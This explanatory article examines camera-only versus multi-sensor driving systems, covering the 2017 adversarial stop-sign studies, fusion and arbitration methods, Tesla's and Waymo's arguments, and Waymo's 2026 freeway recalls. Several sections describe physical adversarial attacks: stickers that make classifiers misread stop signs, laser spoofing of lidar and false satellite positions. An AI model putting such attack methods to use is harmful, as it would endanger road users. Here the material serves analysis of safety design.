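# Should a safety-critical AI system act on a single perception signal? Camera-only driving, sensor fusion and the failures of combined systems

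## How a driving system combines what it senses, and what counts as a single signal

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle with little or no help from a person. Some manufacturers use only cameras to sense the road. Others add radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Many also store a detailed map. Each of these is a signal, a source of information the system can act on, and any of them can be wrong. Engineers disagree about how many signals a vehicle needs before it can safely brake or keep driving.

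### The stop sign of 2017

Much of the public argument goes back to one altered stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) set out to make an image classifier misread a real road sign. A classifier is a program that gives a picture a label and a confidence score. The team trained one on photographs of American signs in 17 categories, each reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and it labelled 91% of the test pictures correctly. With full access to the classifier's inner workings, they computed which parts of a stop sign to alter so that the classifier would return "Speed Limit 45" from many distances and angles. A sign altered this way is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose so that a machine-learning model misreads it.

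They tried three alterations on the stop sign: a full-size poster that made the sign look slightly faded, stickers that resembled graffiti of the words "love" and "hate", and a few black and white rectangles resembling street art. They photographed each from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign in every photograph of the poster and the rectangles, and in 10 of the 15 photographs of the graffiti. The other five graffiti photographs were all taken from ten feet or nearer. The team also fixed a phone camera to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The classifier made the same error in all the sampled frames of the poster and 84.8% of those of the rectangles. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, gave a speed-limit label in 80% of the still photographs and 87.5% of the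 frames from the moving car.

The phone recorded video, and the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier, so no car misread anything. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the share of pictures given the intended wrong label fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, though the label "stop" still disappeared in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

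The cropping matters because a vehicle needs a detector, a program that searches a whole scene for objects and draws a box around each before labelling it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A few months later, in December, the original team described new stickers designed to fool YOLO in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017). With these stickers on the stop sign, the detectors found it only when the camera was three or four feet away, although the effect was weaker on Faster RCNN, which the stickers were not designed to fool.

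Readers took all this to be about cars, with some reason. The researchers chose road signs because of self-driving vehicles, and they asserted in their December post that a real autonomous vehicle "would not see the STOP". SC Magazine went further, reporting that the researchers had "tricked self-driving cars", and the security writer Bruce Schneier titled his widely read post *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017). Morris (2017) used a similar headline, *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, but added that the team had tested no commercial system and quoted their statement that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". Other researchers have since tested whether altered signs change what a production car does.

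### From the sign to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, divides what a vehicle does between receiving light from a sign and pressing the brakes into perception, planning and control. The sensors supply data to perception.

Suppose the vehicle is 250 feet from a stop sign. The sign fills a small patch of the camera's picture. Perception software finds the patch, labels it as a stop sign, estimates how far away the sign is, and tracks it from frame to frame as it grows. The planner turns the estimated scene into a path and a speed. It works out where the vehicle is, predicts what other road users will do, and schedules a stop at the line. Control software then sends commands to the brakes and steering.

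Khan and colleagues stress that each stage depends on the correctness of the output before it, so an error in perception can lead to a wrong path and then a wrong braking command. But the planner may have other information that contradicts the bad label, or the system may correct the label a second later, while there is still time to act. An error in one component therefore differs from a system-level effect, which is a change in what the whole vehicle does. The 2017 experiments measured only component errors.

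### What each signal contributes

Cameras, lidar and radar are different modalities: kinds of sensing that rest on different physics and so have different weaknesses.

Cameras are cheap and record colour, texture and lettering at high resolution. A single picture does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it. Darkness and glare degrade the image, and software can mistake a picture of an object for the object itself. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* described image-recognition software that mistook cyclists pictured on the back of a van for real ones.

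Lidar produces a cloud of points, each with three coordinates, which gives precise depth all around the vehicle, day and night. Danny Atsmon, chief executive of the simulation firm Cognata, told the magazine that lidar cannot sense glass or tell a red traffic signal from a green one. An attacker can also fire laser pulses at the sensor to create points where there is no object.

Radar measures range and direction, and it gets speed directly from the shift in frequency of the returning wave. It keeps working in fog and rain, but its resolution is much lower than that of a camera or a lidar. People and trees also reflect radio waves, though more weakly than metal does, so Atsmon's summary that radar "senses mainly metal" is a little too strong.

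A stored map, which engineers call a map prior, holds the positions of lanes, signs and signals from an earlier survey or from other cars, so ice on a sign doesn't affect it. In an anecdote that illustrates this, a reader of Schneier on Security who evidently drove a Tesla said that on a winter morning the displayed speed limit changed to 45 miles an hour at the right place, although ice completely covered the sign. Another reader asked whether the map or the signs should take priority when a city changes its signs overnight and the two no longer match. A map also depends on the vehicle knowing where it is, so a false satellite position can make an accurate map misleading.

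A stop sign provides fewer separate signals than this list suggests. Radar may return an echo from the metal plate, and lidar can measure where the plate stands and perhaps make out its eight sides, but only a camera can pick up the red paint and the word. A car with all three modalities may therefore still have only one live means of reading the sign, with the map as the main check on it. In one of the earliest replies to the sticker experiment, Tarek El-Gaaly, a research scientist at the self-driving start-up Voyage, suggested that multiple cameras and lidar sensors could provide failsafes, and that a car could also use context, such as knowing that it should not travel at highway speed in an urban area (Autoblog, 2017). For a misread sign, context is the stronger of his two suggestions.

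### How fusion works, and what happens when signals disagree

Sensor fusion combines several signals into one estimate of what is around the vehicle. Designs differ in where they combine the signals and in who or what sets each sensor's weight.

Early fusion joins raw or nearly raw data before any detection. In the usual radar version, described in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), software projects the radar points onto the camera image using a calibration matrix that records how the two sensors sit relative to each other. A network then learns from the combined image. The network has all the evidence from the start, but this method requires heavy computation and exact calibration. If a sensor shifts slightly, the radar points land on the wrong pixels.

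In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own detections, and the system then matches them or takes a vote. If a van is ahead, for example, the lidar software groups its points into a three-dimensional box, and the fusion software projects that box onto the camera image, where it covers a square of 200 by 200 pixels. The camera's detector has drawn a square of the same size, labelled "van", 20 pixels further to the right. The two squares share 36,000 pixels and together cover 44,000, so their overlap, the shared area divided by the total area, is about 0.82. If the matching threshold is 0.5, the system records one object, with its label from the camera and its distance from the lidar.

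Suppose the pictured cyclists are on the back of that van, and the camera's detector draws a box of 60 by 150 pixels around one of them and labels it "cyclist". The box lies wholly inside the lidar's square, so the two share 9,000 pixels out of a total of 40,000, an overlap of about 0.23. The rule finds no match, so the system has camera evidence of a cyclist but no lidar evidence of one.

The system then performs arbitration, using a rule or learned behaviour to decide what happens when signals disagree. If the designers discard every detection that has no match from another sensor, the system correctly ignores the cyclist pictured on the van, but it also ignores any real cyclist the lidar software overlooked. That is a miss, a failure to detect something that is there. If the designers instead keep every detection, the system still responds to the real cyclist, but it may also brake for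 the picture. That is a false alarm, the detection of something that is not there. A single detector involves a similar trade-off. Lu and colleagues point out that a detector that proposes too few boxes risks missing objects, while searching through more boxes to place them accurately creates problems with false positives. Fusion gives designers more evidence, but they still have to choose the balance between misses and false alarms.

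In learned fusion, nobody writes that rule down. A neural network combines the data, and training sets how much each sensor counts. The common form works at an intermediate level. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), each sensor's data first pass through a network that extracts features, numerical summaries of what may matter in the scene, and the system then merges the features from all the sensors on a grid that represents the ground from above. The textbook calls this bird's-eye view the workhorse of current practice. Its drawback for a safety engineer is that arbitration still takes place, but inside the network. If the camera features indicate a cyclist and the lidar features indicate a flat panel, the engineer can't look up what the network will do and has to test it.

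*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, credits late fusion with modularity and tolerance of partial sensor failure, and reports that designers often choose it for safety-critical functions such as collision avoidance. The labels are loose, however. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the term "late fusion" to a network that joins camera and radar features after processing them separately, without matching finished detections. Some systems also mix the types. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes HydraFusion, which switches between early, middle and late fusion according to the driving scene, and notes that the system's choice depends on understanding the scene accurately. A reader who knows only that a car "uses sensor fusion" therefore knows little about how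 it behaves when its sensors disagree.

### Four meanings of "a single signal"

The phrase "a single signal" is just as loose. It can mean one physical sensor, such as the camera behind the windscreen; one modality, in which case eight cameras still count as one signal; the output of one classifier, regardless of which sensor supplied the image; or one moment, such as a single video frame. A system can use a single signal in any one of these senses and several in the others.

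| System | Physical sensors | Modalities | Outputs that bear on the scene | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 test with still photographs | one | one | one | one |
| 2017 test from a moving car | one | one | one | many |
| Camera-only car | several | one | several | many |
| Car with cameras, lidar and radar | several | three | several | many |

A camera-only car therefore relies on a single modality, but it combines many signals within it. Tesla, which removed the radar from its cars, still fits several cameras that look in different directions, and the software uses a stream of frames from them. Mud on one lens leaves the other cameras working, but thick fog affects them all at once. The dispute over camera-only driving is about this shared weakness, so evidence that one classifier misread one sign does not settle it.

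The replies to the sticker experiment show how easily people shift between meanings of "single signal". In July 2017, as Quartz reported, an earlier paper from the Illinois group behind the detector tests argued that an altered sign could not reliably fool a car, because the car would view it from many angles and distances. That argument was about single moments. Within five days, researchers at OpenAI had printed a picture of a kitten that a classifier labelled a monitor or a desktop computer from a range of angles and distances. The drive-by tests showed the same problem with signs, since a majority vote over frames does not help when most of the frames are misclassified. One of Schneier's readers proposed a more accurate headline, "Researchers find a way to fool a classifier that they themselves built", which is an objection about single outputs. El-Gaaly's phrase "multiple cameras and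 lidar sensors" combined two further meanings, because lidar adds a modality, whereas a second camera adds a sensor that photographs the same stickers in the same light.

In the specialist literature, Khan and colleagues also use the heading "single-sensor" for systems that rely on one primary modality, including camera-only systems that build a three-dimensional scene from several cameras at once. Someone who reads the term literally will picture a car with one camera and conclude that the design is reckless. A defender of the design will correctly answer that the car has many cameras and many frames, but this doesn't address the worry about fog.

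If "single" means a single modality, three positions remain. The first is that one good modality is enough if the software interpreting it is good enough. The second is that any sensible system combines several different signals, so that an error in one does not decide what the vehicle does. The third is that combined systems have failures of their own, which arise when they match signals, weight them and arbitrate between them, and that engineers understand these failures poorly.

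## The case for relying on cameras alone

Tesla, the electric-car maker led by Elon Musk, is the most prominent defender of the view that one good type of sensor is enough. Its robotaxi service, which opened in Austin in 2025, uses only cameras (Electrek, 2026). Musk, his engineers and some outside researchers have given several arguments for this design. The arguments vary a good deal in strength, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another.

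### How Tesla came to drop its other sensors

Tesla initially combined cameras with other sensors. In 2016 it announced that all its new cars would carry the hardware for full self-driving. According to Electrek's *Tesla announces it’s moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022), that hardware included eight cameras, a front-facing radar and several ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with pulses of sound. Tesla left out lidar. Musk called it "a fool's errand" in 2019 and has complained that such sensors are expensive and unnecessary, according to Mathews's *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (2025).

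Tesla began removing radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021, and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. In October 2022 it announced that it would also remove the 12 ultrasonic sensors, although the replacement software was not ready. CarExpert's *Teslas temporarily losing functions with removal of sensors* quoted the company's promise to restore the missing parking features once the cameras performed as well as the old sensors. *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* (Thubron, 2022) noted Tesla's claim that cars without radar had kept or improved their safety ratings.

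Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) reports that some of Tesla's own engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep the radar and that he overruled them. The later decision to drop ultrasonic sensors "rattled his top engineers", according to Briefly's *Inside the rise of the Elon Musk lieutenant leading Tesla's self-driving gamble*, and a former member of the team, Lewey Geselowitz, recalled months of training the software to work without the sensors. These accounts show disagreement inside the company but don't settle who was right.

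### What a camera-only car still combines

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's vision team, explained the design in *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), a recorded presentation given with Musk, Ashok Elluswamy and others. Tesla's earlier software had analysed each camera's picture separately and combined the results with hand-written code that was extremely hard to tune. Kerbs that looked right in the picture ended up in the wrong place on the ground, because placing them takes an accurate distance for every pixel. A single large vehicle could also stretch across five of the eight cameras, so that no camera showed all of it. Tesla replaced this software with a neural network that learns to fuse all eight pictures into a three-dimensional layout of the scene, using cameras as the only type of sensor.

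The network also uses stored information from earlier frames. It saves some at short intervals, 27 milliseconds in Karpathy's example, so that it can still account for a car briefly hidden behind another. It saves more each time the vehicle travels a fixed distance, so that an arrow painted on the road well before a junction is still available after a long wait at a red light. Its inputs include the car's own speed and acceleration. Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, listed the inputs in January 2026 as video, vehicle motion and navigation data. Musk has also mentioned sound, for detecting emergency vehicles.

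Software can work out distances that no single picture contains by combining successive frames with the car's own speed. Leaf Jiang, whose start-up NODAR builds camera-based distance sensing, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* (2021) that software that infers distance from visual cues may confuse an adult 50 metres away with a child 25 metres away. If the adult is 1.8 metres tall and the child 0.9, they fill the same height in the picture. After the car drives ten metres towards them, which takes half a second at 72 kilometres an hour, the adult is 40 metres away and looks 25% taller, while the child is 15 metres away and looks 67% taller. If both are standing still, the software can use this difference to tell them apart.

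Jiang's method compares pictures from two widely spaced cameras and calculates distance by triangulation. He considers this more dependable than learned cues because, like lidar, it is based on physics. It also uses only cameras, so the case for cameras doesn't depend on Tesla's way of using them. Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell University, thought Tesla's front cameras were too close together for triangulation.

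### Driving by sight

Musk's oldest argument is that people already drive this way. At the 2021 presentation he described driving as "almost entirely vision", with a biological neural network doing what Tesla wants a silicon one to do. Road builders convey information visually, through paint, lettering and coloured lights. The argument is that if light carries enough information for a person to drive safely, it also carries enough for a machine with cameras. Dmitri Dolgov of the rival robotaxi company Waymo agreed that people can drive "with just eyes", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, but he argued that weak sensing stops a system from becoming much safer than a person.

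Human drivers show that lidar and radar are not necessary for driving at a human standard. But people drive with both eyes and a brain, and a camera-only car has to match both. In 2021, Weinberger doubted that it could match the brain, because a person can reason about an unfamiliar situation and a trained network could not. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the objection about the brain may be weaker now.

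The cameras also have limits. In October 2026, Musk named detecting objects in low light as one of the main obstacles to running Tesla's robotaxis later at night, according to *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* on the Turkish site DonanımHaber. The hard case was a small dark or grey animal on a grey road. Earlier that year, he had shared an image reconstructed from the cameras' photon counts as evidence that they could see at night and in strong glare. The two statements are compatible, since a camera can produce a readable picture of a dark street with too little contrast to pick out a cat. Human drivers also miss cats in the dark, so the admission matters most to anyone who wants the car to do better than a person, as Musk claims it will.

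### When sensors disagree

In August 2025 Musk wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" This problem of arbitration is real. A car that follows its radar may brake hard for the echo of a metal gantry above a clear motorway, and one that always follows its cameras will eventually drive into a stopped lorry that the radar detected.

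A bad rule for choosing between two sensors can make them worse than one. Suppose a car's cameras and radar disagree 1,000 times, and the cameras are right in 900 of those cases. A car that picks a sensor at random gets about 500 right, while a car with no radar gets 900, so Musk is correct that removing radar can help. But a car that has radar and always follows its cameras also gets 900 right, so the harm comes from the rule, not the radar. The camera-only car is still wrong in the other 100 cases, and it has no radar reading to warn it of a possible error.

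Musk's argument conflates two claims. The first, that disagreement between sensors takes work to resolve, is true, because engineers have to design a rule or train a network to apply one, and then test it. The second, that ignoring the disagreement is safer, holds only if the best rule they can build does worse than the cameras alone. That may have been the case at Tesla in 2021, with the radar and software it had then, but it isn't true of sensors in general. Tesla also still had to resolve disagreements after removing the radar, since eight overlapping cameras can produce conflicting evidence about the same lorry. It dealt with those conflicts by training a better network rather than by removing cameras.

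Musk offered one piece of evidence, claiming that contention between sensors is "why Waymos can't drive on highways". Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Electrek pointed out that when he wrote this, they were already driving on freeways with employees aboard and nobody at the wheel, whereas Tesla's robotaxis used freeways only under an employee's supervision. Three months later, on 12 November 2025, Waymo opened freeway rides to some paying passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). It later added freeway rides in Miami and Austin.

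The service has since run into serious trouble. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in six separate events in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and began to readmit passengers on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

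The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered another construction closure, and the next day one tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every city (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy on 20 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

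Musk's claim was therefore false when he made it, and months of public service refuted it again. The current suspension does not support it. In the July filing, Waymo attributed the defect to software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Neither Waymo in that filing nor the California regulator in its published reasons mentioned sensors disagreeing. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, so sensor disagreement could have played some part, but there is no evidence that it did.

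Waymo has a good record overall, despite any problems caused by contention between its sensors. According to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% below that of human drivers, although the institute's researchers warned that differences in crash reporting make the comparison difficult. The figure doesn't measure how the same cars would perform without lidar and radar.

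### When the second sensor is a poor one

Musk had made a narrower and better argument in May 2021, when he told Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, in private messages that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". The radar in Tesla's cars had low resolution, and if software gives too much weight to crude measurements, the combined estimate is worse than the camera's alone. Lambert, a severe critic of Musk on this subject, concedes that badly fused data adds noise.

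Karpathy told a computer-vision conference in 2021 that Tesla's vision-only system significantly outperformed its previous approach after training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video. At Tesla's own event that August, he showed a clip in which the speeds estimated from video almost exactly matched the radar's. Weinberger thought the justification for dropping radar made sense.

This evidence doesn't show what the new system would have gained from keeping the radar, because a newly trained system differs from its predecessor in more than its sensors. Tesla had also used radar data to help prepare the training video. In the clip, radar served as the standard of accuracy, and a match in conditions where both sensors work well is little evidence of how cameras perform in fog. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Lambert quotes, replied to Musk that every sensor has a margin of error and that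 fusion reduces it. Fusion does so on average if the software weights the sensors correctly.

In the same exchange, Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but added that no such radar existed. Lambert sent him examples of high-definition radars already on the market and got no answer. Waymo now fits six high-definition radars to its cars. By Musk's own account, his argument applied to the radar he could get in 2021, and it has grown weaker as radar has improved. His 2025 posts left out this qualification.

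He also said at the time that snow, rain and dust scatter lidar's laser light. This is a fair point, because a second sensor helps less if the same weather degrades both, but it applies less to radar.

### Cost and data

"Cameras are dirt cheap compared to lidar," Weinberger told IEEE Spectrum. A carmaker can therefore put them in every car it sells. If it sells 500,000 cars, all of them can collect video for training, while companies with small fleets of expensive vehicles collect far less.

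Lower cost can also improve safety, because a cheaper system can be fitted to more cars. As an invented example, if one car in a hundred would otherwise crash each year, a cheap system that prevents 20% of crashes would prevent 2,000 a year when fitted to a million cars. An expensive system that prevents 60% would prevent 600 when fitted to 100,000 cars. A regulator who insisted on the expensive system could therefore end up with more people hurt. This reasoning is sound for systems that assist a human driver, and it doesn't depend on cameras alone being safer than cameras with lidar.

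This argument is harder to apply to a car with no driver. Marc Pollefeys, a professor at ETH Zurich who has worked on camera-based driving, observed that an automatic brake that backs up a human driver can be acceptable even if it occasionally misses a pedestrian. The same failure is not acceptable in a system with sole control, and a cheap system that crashes more often than people do would cause more harm as more cars used it. Pollefeys and Weinberger also doubted that data alone could make camera-based systems reliable enough. More video covers more of the rare events, but some events are unique, and Pollefeys called making ten times fewer mistakes "a gigantic effort".

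The price difference has also shrunk. Waymo reports that lidar and radar have become much cheaper and that its sixth-generation system needs fewer than half as many cameras as the previous one. Waymo has an interest in the matter, however, and gave no prices. The new system still has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars by DonanımHaber's count, while Tesla uses eight cameras. Tesla's equipment is very probably still cheaper, but Musk's 2019 complaint about expensive sensors is somewhat weaker now.

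### Understanding the scene

At a conference in January 2026, Elluswamy stated what is now Tesla's main argument: "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" (New India Abroad, *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim*, 2026). In his view, the cameras already capture enough information, and the hard part is extracting it.

Waymo provides the best evidence that some driving failures come from misreading a scene or choosing the wrong response, rather than from too little sensor data. Its cars drove between cones into closed lanes even though they used three types of sensor. Measuring each cone's position more exactly would not have shown that the lane was closed. Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some of them passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, according to CBS News' *California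 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These look like failures of interpretation or decision-making, which more sensors would probably not have prevented. Tesla has not solved the problem either. Federal regulators were investigating 58 incidents in which its driving software allegedly broke traffic laws, in some cases by running red lights.

The second half, that cameras already capture enough, is a separate and weaker claim. It is plausible in good light, as the adult and the child show. In thick fog or low sun, the light that reaches the lens may carry almost no trace of the car ahead, and no network can extract what the camera did not record. Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now chief product officer at General Motors, defended radar on these grounds in October 2026. *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia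 lui Elon Musk* (2026), an article on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that he also called the vision-only position almost dogmatic. He is not a neutral judge, because General Motors is building a system with all three modalities, but the physical limit he describes is not in dispute.

A defender of cameras can answer that a careful person slows down or stops in fog, and a camera-only car can do the same. Tesla's robotaxi terms already warn that bad weather may limit the service. The car has to detect, while it still has room to stop, that its images are too poor to drive on. A federal investigation into Tesla's driving software in low visibility is relevant to how well this works in practice.

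## The case that a sensible system combines many signals

Defenders of combined sensing, most prominently Waymo, start from the conditions in which cameras perform worst, such as thick fog and low sun. They argue that every sensor fails in some conditions, but that sensors relying on different physics fail in different ones, so a system that combines them can detect and survive a failure in any one of them.

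### Why different physics fail in different conditions

A camera is a passive sensor because it records light from other sources, such as the sun or a lamp. Lidar and radar are active because they send out their own energy and measure what returns. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* quotes a talk in which Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says this is why lidar and radar work just as well in pitch darkness or facing a blinding sunset. A low sun can wash out a camera's picture of a pedestrian while a lidar still detects its laser pulses reflecting off her coat.

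Fog affects cameras, lidar and radar differently because they use different wavelengths. Visible light and lidar pulses have wavelengths of roughly one thousandth of a millimetre. Fog droplets are about ten times larger, so they scatter both. Most automotive radar works at around 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about four millimetres. That is hundreds of times the size of a droplet, so the waves pass through fog with little loss.

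The same long wavelength blurs the radar's picture. The smallest angle a sensor can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna or lens. For a radar antenna ten centimetres wide, this angle is about 0.04 radians, which spans four metres at a distance of 100 metres, more than the width of a lane. A camera lens five millimetres wide can in principle resolve about one centimetre at that distance. No single sensor small enough for a car can both see through fog as well as radar and resolve detail as finely as a camera, so a car needs both sensors to do both.

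Detecting a sensor failure is easier than driving safely despite it. If the radar detects a stopped object 80 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them must be wrong, and the system has to work out which before it can safely drive on. A washed-out image may show that the camera is at fault, or the lidar may confirm the radar's reading. If neither helps, the car can at least slow down.

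### The altered stop sign again

Suppose a car approaches the sticker-covered stop sign from 2017 and its classifier returns "Speed Limit 45". Those who favor combining signals would say this error should matter little, because the car has at least four other reasons to stop.

One such signal is the map. If a survey recorded a stop sign at that corner, last night's stickers don't alter the record. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes its maps as "another input" and compares them to a mental memory. It says the map lets the onboard computer concentrate on what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. But the map may have no entry for a sign that a road crew put up this morning, so anyone who alters that sign only has to fool the live sensors.

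An attacker could also put up a fake stop sign where the map shows none. If the car gives its map priority over its cameras, it will drive past the fake sign, but also past a real one that a road crew has put up and the map doesn't show. With the cameras given priority, it will stop for both. Stopping unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than missing a real stop sign, though a driver close behind may not expect it.

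Earlier frames help if the car read the sign correctly from further away. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, and Tesla's network also stores information from earlier frames. But the graffiti stickers of 2017 produced the speed-limit label in every still photograph taken from more than ten feet away. If a car travelling at 20 miles an hour first read the sign correctly at ten feet, it would have to brake at about 13 metres per second squared to stop in time. Tyres on a dry road allow perhaps eight or nine. Earlier frames would have let this car stop in time only if it had recognised the sign from beyond 40 feet, where the team took no still photographs.

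Third, the surroundings contain clues. Cars crossing ahead, a painted stop line and a line of braking vehicles all suggest a junction. A trained network may well pick up such clues, though most of them are missing on an empty road at night. Waymo also uses a vision-language model, a network that handles both pictures and text, to give the driving software hints about unusual scenes. Its published example is a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision, which is quite different from inferring a stop sign that the cameras have misread.

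The last reason is that a separate system can check the planned path. Waymo's cars have an onboard validation layer that examines every path the driving software proposes and can reject one that breaks a traffic law or risks a collision. It should catch a plan to drive into crossing traffic. It can also reject a plan to drive through an empty junction if it checks the map for the sign, but if it relies on the perception network that misread the sign as a speed-limit sign, the plan will look legal. Waymo explained in the 2025 post that its model's descriptions of objects and road layout make validation possible while the car is moving, so at least some of the checking probably uses the same network's output.

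The two companies' public statements confirm some of these defences and leave others to presumption.

| Other ground for stopping | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Map entry for the sign | Known | Navigation data known; stop-sign entries presumed |
| Earlier frames | Known | Known |
| Cross traffic and other signs of a junction | Presumed | Presumed |
| Separate check on the path | Known, but it might not catch this error | Not known |

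A camera-only car could have a detailed map, a memory, the ability to use context and a veto on its own plans, since none of the four requires lidar or radar. The altered sign is therefore a good reason to combine several signals, but it does little to justify adding a second type of sensor. The case for lidar and radar rests on the difficulty cameras have detecting pedestrians in the dark and lorries in fog.

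### What Waymo has built

In February 2026 Waymo described its sixth-generation system, the sensors and computers for its newest cars. Its 17-megapixel cameras let the car cover its surroundings with fewer cameras, and built-in cleaners remove water and dirt. Short-range lidars cover much of the same area as the cameras, so software can attach accurate distances to objects in the image. Waymo considers this critical near pedestrians and opening car doors, where a few centimetres matter. It also redesigned the lidar to reduce distortion near highly reflective signs, and says new algorithms have improved the radar in rain and snow.

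Dolgov said in an interview for the podcast Cheeky Pint that the lidars, radars and cameras each cover 360 degrees around the car. The cars also carry microphones, a fourth type of sensor, which can often pick up a siren and the direction it is moving before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

Waymo combines these data with a learned network called the sensor fusion encoder, which takes in camera, lidar and radar data and produces a list of objects along with numerical features for later stages. Tsui's conference slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show the vehicle's own recent history as another input, and a final network that generates driving actions and predicts what others will do. This is closer to Tesla's approach than the companies' public dispute suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Waymo's model as a hybrid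 that pairs a sensor fusion encoder with a vision-language part much like the systems that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe.

Waymo presents its validation layer as a way to address how hard learned systems are to interpret. In its August post, the company warns that a pure end-to-end system, a single network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands, makes it hard to understand how the car reached a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried such systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation.

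The validation layer is a sound idea because a checker only has to recognise a bad plan, not produce a good one. But Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based", so it can make mistakes too. It also depends on correct information, because a check against traffic law cannot enforce a lane closure that the software has failed to recognise, as happened on the freeways in 2026.

### "They're not backups to each other"

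Dolgov set out the broader case in August 2026, in a talk at Startup School, run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Slashdot, he said that cameras, lidar and radar are "not backups to each other" and that together they give a view "vastly superior to what you get with any one sensor". Yet in its February description, his company said that lidar and radar would provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. In the same talk, he also mentioned protection against a leaf or branch covering a camera, which is a backup function.

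The two descriptions fit different tasks. All three sensors can help detect a solid object ahead, so if one fails the others can take over. Only a camera can tell whether a traffic light is red. A car that loses its cameras may still be able to avoid a pedestrian while it pulls over, but it cannot go on driving through a city. Dolgov's phrase fairly describes normal driving, in which each sensor supplies something the others measure badly or not at all, but it is misleading about emergencies.

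His other main claim was that "weak sensing" gives "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a camera-only system makes 100 serious errors in ten million miles. In 95 cases the software misread a usable picture, and in the other five the picture lacked the information the software needed. If each new version of the software removes nine tenths of the remaining misreadings, the total falls from 100 to 14.5, then to about 6, then to just over 5, after which new versions barely reduce it. If lidar and radar supply the missing information in four of those five cases, the total can fall almost to one.

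In this example, the case for adding sensors depends on how safe the system must be. If human drivers make 20 such errors over the same distance, a camera-only system with a floor of five is already much safer than they are. Dolgov concedes part of this, calling cameras "a very reasonable way to go" for anyone who wants roughly to match human performance or build an assistance product. His objection applies only to full autonomy at a strongly superhuman standard. He also granted that more sensors add complexity, which can itself cause errors. A camera-only car can also lower its floor by refusing to drive in fog, but this leaves its passengers stranded.

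So Dolgov and Musk could agree on the shape of the curve and still disagree about the level at which it flattens. CleanTechnica's long extract from the talk gives no figure for it. Without one, the claim is plausible but doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular camera-only car is safe enough.

### What Waymo has not shown

The August post says that after more than 200 million miles "the data is clear" and cameras alone are not enough. Those miles cannot show that, because Waymo's cars drove all of them with cameras, lidar and radar.

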